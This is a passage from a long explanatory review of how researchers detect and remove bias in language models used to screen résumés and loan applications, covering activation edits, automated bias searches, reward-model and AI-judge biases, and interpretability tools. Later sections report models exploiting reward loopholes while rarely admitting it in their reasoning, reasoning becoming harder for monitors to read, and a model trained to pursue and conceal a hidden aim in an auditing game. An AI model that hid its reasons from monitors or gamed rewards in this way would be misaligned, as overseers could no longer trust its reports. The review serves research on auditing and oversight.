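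4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The researchers did the same for gender and subtracted both corrections at every token and every layer.

Suppose one group averages 4 along the race direction and the other averages 2, so the midpoint is 3. A résumé that produces a value of 4.5 has 1.5 subtracted from it, and one that produces 1.8 has 1.2 added. Both end up at 3, so later layers can no longer use this value to distinguish them. Values along other directions, such as programming experience, don't change.

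The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in all the tests, and most were below 1. The edit also shrank the gaps between the colleges, even though the invented scenarios contained no information about Howard or Georgetown. That is the best evidence that the models had been reacting to race rather than, for example, the strength of a computing department.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Setting the race direction to zero instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

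The edit also raised the smaller Gemma 3's interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0% when the prompt included company details. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't explain the whole increase. With two groups of equal size, closing a 12-point gap by interviewing more of the disfavoured group would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. An employer who used the edit would get more equal decisions, but quite a few decisions would also change for reasons unrelated to equality. A bank that rents a closed model can't use the edit.

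### Résumés that language models wrote themselves

Applicants use language models too, often to write the résumés that other language models then screen. Kenza Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan studied both steps. They planned to tell a model that a job seeker was a woman, say that the job seeker was a man, or leave gender out, and then compare the résumés it wrote. They registered this plan as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) and published the results as *Automating Inequality?* in *PNAS* in November 2026.

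The six models were much newer than those in the other studies: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2 and the somewhat older Llama 3.3. They wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with 60 from each model for each occupation. According to a Russian news report, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), the women's résumés more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a separate program to guess gender from the remaining text, which it did correctly 81% of the time.

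When the models scored the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. The two biases cancelled out in the average, much as the landline in the made-up loan network helped rich applicants and hurt poor ones.

A woman's score could suffer in two ways, through the wording of her résumé and through the model's reaction to her gender. Because the researchers could attach either gender to the same document, they could separate the two. Write S(w, m) for the score of a résumé written for a woman but labelled as a man's, and so on. Then

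S(w, w) − S(m, m) = [S(w, w) − S(m, w)] + [S(m, w) − S(m, m)].

The left side is the whole gap. Only the wording changes in the first bracket, and only the label changes in the second. Both contributed to the gap. Adding detail about education and experience to the prompt made the wording less stereotyped, but the models still judged the same document differently when its label changed.

Even a 2.7% difference in a score can change who gets invited, because employers usually invite only the candidates above some cut-off, and many scores lie close together. In a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), calls the differences small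 and urges caution, but notes that a model could apply them automatically to thousands or even millions of applications.

The models also recommended salaries. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference could reach about $186. When the prompt gave a name instead of a gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more.

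Asking the models to be neutral about gender changed little. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of the occupation. Neither instruction helps an employer remove a gap of 2.7%, particularly when the gap favours one gender for roofers and the other for nurses.

Carrasco Farré recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time, since an audit of averages would pass a system that isn't fair in any particular job. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reports that earlier audits of a real hiring platform missed racial gaps for the same reason. But separate audits need far more data. The bank needed 2,070 pairs per test to find effects of 3 points among a hundred features, and at that rate 98 occupations would take over 200,000 pairs. Grouping similar occupations takes less data, but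 it requires a good guess about which ones belong together, such as the Bocconi researchers' choice to group them by share of women.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes the study's limits. All the prompts were in English and about the American labour market, and no real employer or applicant took part. Nobody knows how many women have missed an interview because of such a bias.

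### Biases in opposite directions

Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about whom the models favour, and three further studies of hiring make this clearer. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 occupations. A 2024 University of Washington study used models that turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank candidates by how similar the lists are. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises the third study, an experiment with five leading models that looked at combinations of race and gender.

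| Study | What varied | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Speakers of standard English |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, pronouns, colleges | Black and female candidates |
| *Automating Inequality?* | Stated gender | Men in men's occupations, women in women's |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | Race, gender, disability | Black, female and non-disabled candidates |
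| University of Washington | Names | White and male candidates |
| VoxDev | Race and gender together | Women, but not Black men |

One possible explanation is that models absorb prejudice from their training text and later training overcorrects it. Some of the evidence fits. The Washington models that ranked candidates by similarity hadn't had the training that teaches chatbots to avoid discrimination. Names common among Black people came out ahead in less than 10% of their tests, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. In the title of their paper, Wang, Shen and Thaler blame alignment, the later training meant to make models behave as their developers want. This training might leave bias about dialect uncorrected because developers didn't think of it.

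The Bocconi models had all been through alignment training, yet they favoured men for mostly male jobs and women for mostly female ones. Information technology is a mostly male field, so a similar pattern in Karvonen and Marks's experiments would have put women at a disadvantage there, but women had an advantage. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. They used different models, which scored candidates in one study and decided whom to interview in the other, and only one study included descriptions of real companies in its prompts. IT is also less male than the occupations where the Bocconi gap was largest.

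An earlier experiment with ChatGPT points to age as another influence. ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, covering 54 occupations. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, then gave their résumés lower scores. A test that changes only the name on a finished résumé can't detect this, because every version has the same work history. A model could favour women in that test and still put them at a disadvantage when it writes their résumés.

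The form of the question can affect whether a bias appears. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that models tended to pick the woman when choosing between an equally qualified man and woman, but women's advantage was negligible when the models rated one CV at a time. An employer who tests a model only by asking for ratings could therefore miss a bias that appears when the model chooses between finalists.

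In the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from ethnic minorities, similar to what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. But the bank can't infer from this how the model will treat an applicant who writes in African American English, because a model can favour a group's names and still be biased against its dialect. The bank would have to test names and dialect separately, on its own applications and with the prompt it intends to use.

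## How can one find a bias that nobody has thought of?

A contrastive experiment can reveal a bias only if somebody picks the right feature to change. A bank can test names, religion and dialect on thousands of applications and never learn that its model reacts to spelling mistakes, because nobody thought to test spelling. The bank can't test every feature either, since even a short letter has too many, down to the placement of each comma.

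In 2026 several research teams used language models to guess what the biases might be. Some have a model read the inputs and list features that might matter. Others have it look for patterns in the outputs that scored well or were strange. Most teams then test the guesses with contrastive experiments, so a wrong guess does little harm beyond wasting computing time.

### From 256 guesses to three biases

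Arcuschin and colleagues start from the inputs. For the loan task, they searched for Claude Sonnet 4's biases using 2,500 synthetic applications, as follows.

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each, which gives 30 varied examples.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads the 30 examples and lists features that might sway a biased human. It sees none of Claude's decisions. For each feature, it also writes one instruction for making the feature more prominent and one for removing or reversing it. For loans it listed 256 features, 65 of them duplicates.
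3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to write two versions of an application.
4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per feature on whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. The search drops a feature if fewer than 75% of its pairs get a good rating. For loans it dropped 39 and kept 152.
5. Claude decides a sample of the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that feature too. This removed 68.
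6. Claude decides 200 pairs for each remaining feature, and the sample grows from stage to stage. The search drops a feature if Claude cites it in more than 30% of the answers in discordant pairs, which removed 59. It also gives up on a feature once a simulation puts its chance of reaching significance below 1%, and stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming. In the end, 22 features fell short of significance on McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, and three reached it.

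Stopping early saves about a third of the model calls.

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for unverbalized biases, which someone reading the model's reasons would miss, so their search drops features that the model cites in its reasons. This also excludes some of the largest effects. In hiring, an address in the employer's city rather than a distant country raised the interview rate by 20 percentage points, but the search left it out because the model discussed location. In another test, good English moved hiring decisions by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. A bank that wants to find all of its model's biases would therefore need to keep the cited features in the test.

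### Mostly familiar biases

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models from five developers, in hiring, loans and university admissions. It found 52 biases, with effects between 1.5 and 6 points. The table shows how many of the seven models had each kind.

| The model favours | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Racial, ethnic or religious minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
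| Fluent Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A zero doesn't mean the models ignore the feature. The search may have dropped it because the models cited it, or o3 may never have proposed it for that task.

The hiring task used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, where the researchers had already found biases in favor of women and Black candidates by hand. The search found both biases again without anyone naming them in advance, which is good evidence that it works for biases of this kind. The effects it measured were smaller, 3 to 5 points rather than the earlier study's 6 to 12, probably because the models reasoned before deciding.

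Of the 52 biases, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which any competent auditor would have tested anyway. Many of them are the same bias measured in different ways. In hiring alone, o3 proposed six versions of gender bias.

The religion bias in Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the 46. o3 had guessed that a loan officer might favour applicants of the majority religion, but the test showed the opposite. Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, which is over 90 more approvals out of 2,500. The published p-value of 0.0000009 implies about 350 discordant pairs, split roughly 220 to 130. It is far below the threshold, which was 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006, because 84 features were still being tested. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the answers in discordant pairs, so the bias counts as unverbalized under the 30% rule.

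The other six biases are less obvious. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was 4 percentage points more likely to interview candidates for a software job if their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. It might have been rewarding language skills in general, or reacting to a hint that the candidate was Hispanic. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This is weak evidence that the models were reacting to ethnicity, because none of the differences passed the full set of statistical tests and QwQ-32B wasn't among the four models.

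Google's two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications 3 to 5 percentage points more often if the text was formal or free of grammatical errors. Formal language had no significant effect on hiring decisions. A bank therefore has to run the search on its own applications and can't rely on a list of biases found in another task.

### Planted biases and repeat runs

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases to see whether the search would find them. For each of 20 features from the loan search, they instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve every applicant with the feature and reject the rest, or the reverse, without mentioning the feature. Of these 40 secret biases, the search found 34 (85%) and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the model that checks for cited reasons wrongly classified the feature as cited. In another 40 cases, they instructed Gemma to state the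 bias openly, and the search correctly dropped all of them.

The experiment shows that the later steps of the search work when the feature is on the list and the effect is large. It does not show that the search finds 85% of all hidden biases. All 20 features came from the search's own list, so o3 had already thought of them, and an instruction to always approve or reject produces a far stronger bias than the 3 points typical of real ones.

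Repeating the search gives a better idea of how much a single run misses. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds, the search found a gender bias every time, biases about English and formal tone four times, and one about ethnic minorities only twice. No two runs contradicted each other. If a search has a 40% chance of finding a bias, three independent searches have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³), so a bank would benefit from running it more than once.

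The measured size of a bias also depends on the wording GPT-4.1-mini happens to produce. When it rewrote the pairs for nine features three times, the direction of the effect never changed, but the effect of Spanish on Gemma 3 12B was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points.

### Features that never reach the test

The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed features (42%), including 65% of those in hiring. These removals were justified because the edits changed more than the feature being tested. To test whether a model prefers long résumés, GPT-4.1-mini shortened some, but this also deleted achievements relevant to any employer. To test for age, it gave some candidates jobs from twenty years ago and others a three-year career, so the "older" candidates had far more experience. To test for school prestige, it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college.

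A model may still react to a feature that the search dropped because it was hard to change in isolation. If an employer runs this search and finds no age bias, the reason may be that the search never managed to test age. A person would then have to test it with a narrower edit, such as adding a date of birth.

Other features are missing because o3 didn't propose them. It reads only 30 applications, and a feature that occurs in 1% of applications has about a one in four chance of appearing in a random 30. It can propose features it hasn't seen, but it is prompted to favour general, high-level ideas and to pay special attention to protected attributes such as race. Unsurprisingly, the search mostly found biases about gender and race. The researchers point out that anyone can change the prompt or add their own features to the list, but then people again have to think of the features themselves.

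### Three spaces between words

Searches that start from outputs have found stranger biases. Several examined reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, and the chatbot then learns to write whatever scores highly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that they still had known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases towards the style of particular chatbots and the order of the answers.

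Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases without a predefined list. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of a public ranking of reward models. A language model read several answers to the same question and their scores, then suggested features that the high-scoring answers shared. It wasn't told that the goal was to find biases, so that it wouldn't just repeat well-known ones. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average score but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the answers without it. The search kept the most promising features, had a language model suggest variations on them, and tested again.

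For answers about politics, one line of guesses began with small spelling mistakes because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Extra space between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with three spaces between words, which also raised the score, though Claude preferred that version only 3% of the time.

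After reading 30 loan applications, o3 would probably not propose triple spaces, and the answers didn't contain them either. The search found triple spaces by testing a guess, changing it slightly and testing again. Arcuschin and colleagues' search for loan biases doesn't do this.

More worryingly, when questions were about events that never happened, adding invented details to the answers raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average. One of the search's findings had prompted the researchers to test for this bias.

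Ten of the 17 candidate biases held up on new questions. They came from seven of the 20 topics, so Wang and colleagues think there are more to find. The method also can't find a bias that Claude shares, because it relies on Claude disagreeing with the reward model.

In further tests with planted biases, the language model usually suggested the planted feature if a fair share of the answers had it, but did worse if nearly all or nearly none did. It often suggested the right feature even when random noise almost hid the effect on the scores. It may therefore be listing whatever stands out in the answers, much as o3 does with loan applications, while the tests mostly determine which features affect the scores.

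### Starting from a strange answer

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from single answers that look odd. They give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sample 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, and an AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause.

One prompt contained a line of code that picks a random number by multiplying a random fraction by the first input, rounding down and adding the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma 3 27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic. In another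 case, a light comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted". When "love" replaced "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

Nobody would have thought to test either feature. But the method only detects large effects. If a model approves an applicant half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points, so the method would miss a bias of 3 points. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead.

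Comparing two models can also suggest features. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing the outputs of two models, generating plain-language hypotheses about how they differ, and testing those hypotheses on further outputs. A bank could use a similar method when a provider updates its model, although it wouldn't reveal a bias that both versions share.

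OpenAI has a method that requires no edits. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a rubric, a list of marking criteria, that leads an AI judge to make the same choices as a reward model. They did this for two of OpenAI's reward models. The first learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and its rubrics rewarded a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise. One also rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The second learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and its rubrics rewarded short, direct answers and penalised made-up details.

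The best rubrics led to the same choice as the first reward model about 76% of the time, so much of its behaviour remains unexplained. A rubric also describes only what the preferred answers have in common, as in Mill's method of agreement. For example, confident answers may tend to be more complete, and the reward model may reward only completeness. Changing only the tone of an answer and scoring it again would show whether tone affects the score.

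### Misleading an AI judge

AI judges are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Companies use them to rank chatbots and select training data. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases that make judges pick the wrong answer. It starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers. A second model rewrites wrong answers to appeal to these biases, and the judge compares them with the right ones. Whenever the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then explain it in more depth. The second model reads these explanations and names further biases, which are used in the next round.

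The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judge models, including a preference for information that sounds new. Rewriting the wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

These lists probably contain many false alarms. Lai and colleagues accept a bias if the judge makes more mistakes on the rewritten answers than on the originals, by any margin. Rewriting about 600 answers will move the error rate slightly up or down even if the supposed bias has no effect, so around half of the wrong guesses could pass by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues use much stricter statistical tests.

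Length is another problem. On a different set of questions, rewriting the answers raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points, but only 2 points of the increase remained when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to the length of the originals. They conclude that length isn't the whole explanation, which may be true. But cutting off the end of an answer can also remove whatever made it persuasive, so the check can't show how much of the effect was due to length.

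The researchers also built a harder test for judges, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, far worse than chance. They kept only wrong answers that had already fooled another model twice, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o errs in ordinary use.

In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues are more careful about cause and effect. They trained language models to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and name the behaviours that caused the difference in score. Another model then tests each behaviour by adding it to the low-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the high-scoring answer, which should lower it. For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 48% from the best trained model. An untrained reader would probably have found many of that model's failed explanations convincing.

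He and colleagues used 50 pairs of answers to identify six ways to raise an answer's score from a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B without improving the answer. These include padding, repeating the user's details, and adding precise figures for uncertainty. An example of the last is following "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a remark about being 80–90% confident in the estimate.

| Search | Where the guesses come from | What changes in the test | One thing it found |
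|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 30 inputs | The application | Minority religions help with loans |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers and their scores | The answer | Triple spaces raise the score |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Strange answers | The prompt | Names in code cause a wrong range |
| Sodhi and colleagues | A reward model's choices | Nothing | Confident answers score well |
| Lai and colleagues | A judge's mistakes and explanations | The wrong answer | New-sounding claims mislead |
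| He and colleagues | Pairs of answers with different scores | Both answers | Padding raises the score |

A bank could also start from outputs by having a language model read a few hundred approved and rejected applications and look for patterns. This would probably miss a bias of 3 percentage points, because among 200 applications, half with a feature and half without, chance alone often produces a difference of 7 points in the approval rate. Reward models are easier to search because they give a score rather than a yes or no, so small effects are visible in a single answer. For loans, it is better to start from inputs, ideally with repeated rounds of variation like those that led to the triple spaces. Either way, the bank should test its guesses on applications it did not use to form them, since a chance pattern in one set will still be there when the bank checks that set again.

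### Does removing the bias work?

He and colleagues tried to retrain three reward models to ignore the six tricks. They took pairs of answers where people had preferred one, added a trick to the other, and trained each reward model to keep preferring the first. Any extra training might help, so they also trained a copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives the scores on RewardHackBench, which tests how well a reward model resists such tricks.

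| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra data | Data with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half the improvement came from the extra training itself. The tricks added about 3 points for the first two models and almost nothing for Skywork. On a second test of bias, they added 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. The models' general ability to tell good answers from bad changed by less than 2 points.

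Lai and colleagues trained two judges in a similar way, and the judges' error rates on a general test fell by about one point, from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%. The same training without the added biases made both judges worse. But training with the added biases had a side effect: the judges made more mistakes on safety questions than before any training, and the error rate of one rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

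Another option is to edit the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues reduced simple biases with a small correction inside the network, without making its scores less useful, but other biases were harder to reduce this way. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last step, which turns the network's activations into a score, and adapts the corrections to each new dataset. It can correct only for features listed beforehand, so it depends on a search like the ones above. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, need no such list, because they use the reward model itself to find answers that it scores wrongly. Wang and colleagues object that the examples from Pathmanathan and Huang's earlier work are hard to turn into a general description of a bias.

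Some biases in a reward model may not need removing. A chatbot that never writes triple spaces during training never earns a reward for them, so it may not learn to write them. Padding and a confident tone are common in chatbots' answers, so they are more likely to spread. OpenAI can now read such preferences in its rubrics, but Sodhi and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether deleting a line from a rubric would make a chatbot behave better.

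## Can a model's stated reasoning or its inner workings show the bias instead?

Searching a loan model for biases can require it to make hundreds of thousands of decisions. The bank could avoid most of that work if the model's written reasons, or the activations behind them, showed what had swayed a decision. Both are worth examining, but researchers have checked them using contrastive experiments and found that neither can replace those experiments yet.

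### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can differ greatly from the actual cause of its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now outdated, but researchers still use the design. A multiple-choice prompt often begins with a few solved examples. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in these examples so that the right answer was always (A), and left the final question unchanged. The models then picked (A) more often, even when it was wrong.

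One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". After ordinary examples, the model explained that the 18-yard box is part of football and answered yes. After the reordered ones, it explained that the phrase belonged to American football or golf and answered no. The second explanation looks odd only when compared with the first. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers swayed by such cues, and only one mentioned the cue.

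Today's leading models reason at length before they answer, which gives the real cause of an answer more chances to appear in the reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked reasoning models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

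*Lie to Me* (2026) gives higher figures for 12 open models. On average, 69.7% of the answers influenced by a hint acknowledged it, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. A model's rate therefore depends on the hints and on what counts as acknowledging one. Judging the answers in *Lie to Me* a second way raised the average to 82.6%.

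Some answers that switch to the hinted option without mentioning the hint also do so by chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model is given the same question twice without a hint, and its answer changes 9% of the time, with the changes spread evenly over three other options. Then 3% of its answers move to any given option by chance. If 20% move to the hinted option when the hint is added, about 3 in every 20 of those would have moved anyway. A model that always reported the hint's influence, and only when there was one, would therefore mention the hint in only about 85% of these answers.

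This matters for Claude Sonnet 4, which cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers in its discordant pairs. Those pairs split roughly 220 to 130, so religion may have changed the decision in as few as 90 of them. Even a model that always reported religion's influence might then have cited it in only about a quarter of the answers. On the other hand, a hint is probably easier for a model to mention than an applicant's religion. Developers train models not to hold religion against applicants, and this training can teach a model to avoid mentioning religion while still letting it affect decisions.

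All these rates come from contrastive experiments. Someone who reads a single chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor can't tell whether the model ignored the hint or followed it silently. They can find out by asking the same question without the hint, enough times to average out chance, but that comparison shows whether the hint has an effect even without the chain of thought.

### Reasoning that gives less away

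The bank may not need a full account of the model's reasons. A looser standard is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a chain of thought, and Guan, Wang and colleagues propose ways to measure this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Written reasoning does fairly well by this standard. They found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

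However, models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that contribute to this. One is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves as models get better at predicting text in their first round of training. The other is controlling what the written reasoning looks like, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for its flagship model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise find, in the UK AI Security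 Institute (AISI) report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

This trend may change little for loans. A model has to write out its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve otherwise. Approving a loan isn't that hard, so the written reasoning doesn't have to include the cause of a 3-point shift.

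Developers could train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning.

If a model approves half of all applicants, the uncertainty about one decision is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Reasoning that always makes the decision clear removes the whole bit. The method made monitoring easier on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and helped monitors predict unsafe answers from other models. I doubt it would do much about the religion bias. When Claude called a debt ratio an insurmountable concern, a reader could already predict the rejection perfectly, but the reasoning didn't mention that religion had changed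 the decision.

The bank could also ask the model whether its decision would have been different without the temple. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer such questions, using the measured effects of thousands of prompt edits as the right answers. The models improved substantially, including on questions about hints, which had not been part of the training. But a model trained on data about itself predicted its own behaviour no better than a different model trained on the same data, so it seems to have learned about itself from the experimental results, as the other model did.

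### Finding a direction and pushing on it

Activations have one advantage over written reasons, because a model has to compute its decision from them. The difficulty is finding the relevant part. The usual method is to subtract one average from another, as Karvonen and Marks did for race. From its 1,000 pairs of letters, a bank with an open model would get the direction

v = average activation with temple − average activation with library.

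The bank can then measure how far a new letter's activation lies along v. If this measurement separates temple letters from library letters, the layer contains information about the temple. This correlation is unsurprising, because even a model that approved every applicant would process the word "temple", and the bank could find a direction for it in that model too.

To learn whether the information affects decisions, the bank has to intervene. It can add a multiple of v to the activations while the model reads the library letters:

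new activation = old activation + α × v,

where α sets how hard to push. If approvals rise from 62.5% towards the 66.0% of the temple letters, the model uses something along v to decide. If they don't move, the model may register the temple without using this direction to decide. Karvonen and Marks's edit was also an intervention, but it removed information.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 to explain the value of intervening on a model's features. Researchers at Anthropic asked the model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and saw a feature for "Texas" become active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misread the feature, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

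Even after an intervention, it can be unclear what a direction represents. Temples and libraries differ in more than religion, and v contains all of those differences. The bank would do better to average over many pairs, such as a church and a museum or a mosque and a sports club, for the same reason that Mill wanted many antidotes.

A newer tool translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild. In one experiment, the description of an activation showed that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt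 an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. The tool sometimes reports that a model believes someone is testing it, and as expected, it reports this less often when researchers make prompts more realistic. But an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The objection seems right to me, and it applies equally to a bank that finds the word "religion" in such a description.

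Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools like this help predict behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools: the natural language autoencoder, sparse autoencoders (which break an activation down into a few directions from a long learned list), or a network that answers questions about activations. None improved its predictions. The tools often revealed both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

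Those edits changed the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. A tool that can't help with effects of that size is unlikely to reveal a 3-point effect. However, the test allowed the tools only to read activations. Changing the activations would have been close to running the experiment itself.

### A model with a secret aim

Tools that read activations have done better in auditing games, in which one group of researchers hides something in a model and others look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a language model to produce whatever reward models wrongly score highly. First they trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some that appeared only in the documents,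 which suggests that it had learned the general aim. Finally, they trained it not to reveal that aim.

Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

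One team's loss is weak evidence that inside access is necessary, though the result is often read that way, because the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The training data in the game was also unusually helpful. It contained documents that explicitly described the biases, so a team could find the answer by searching for the right phrase. As far as anyone knows, no such document exists for Claude Sonnet 4's bias about religion.

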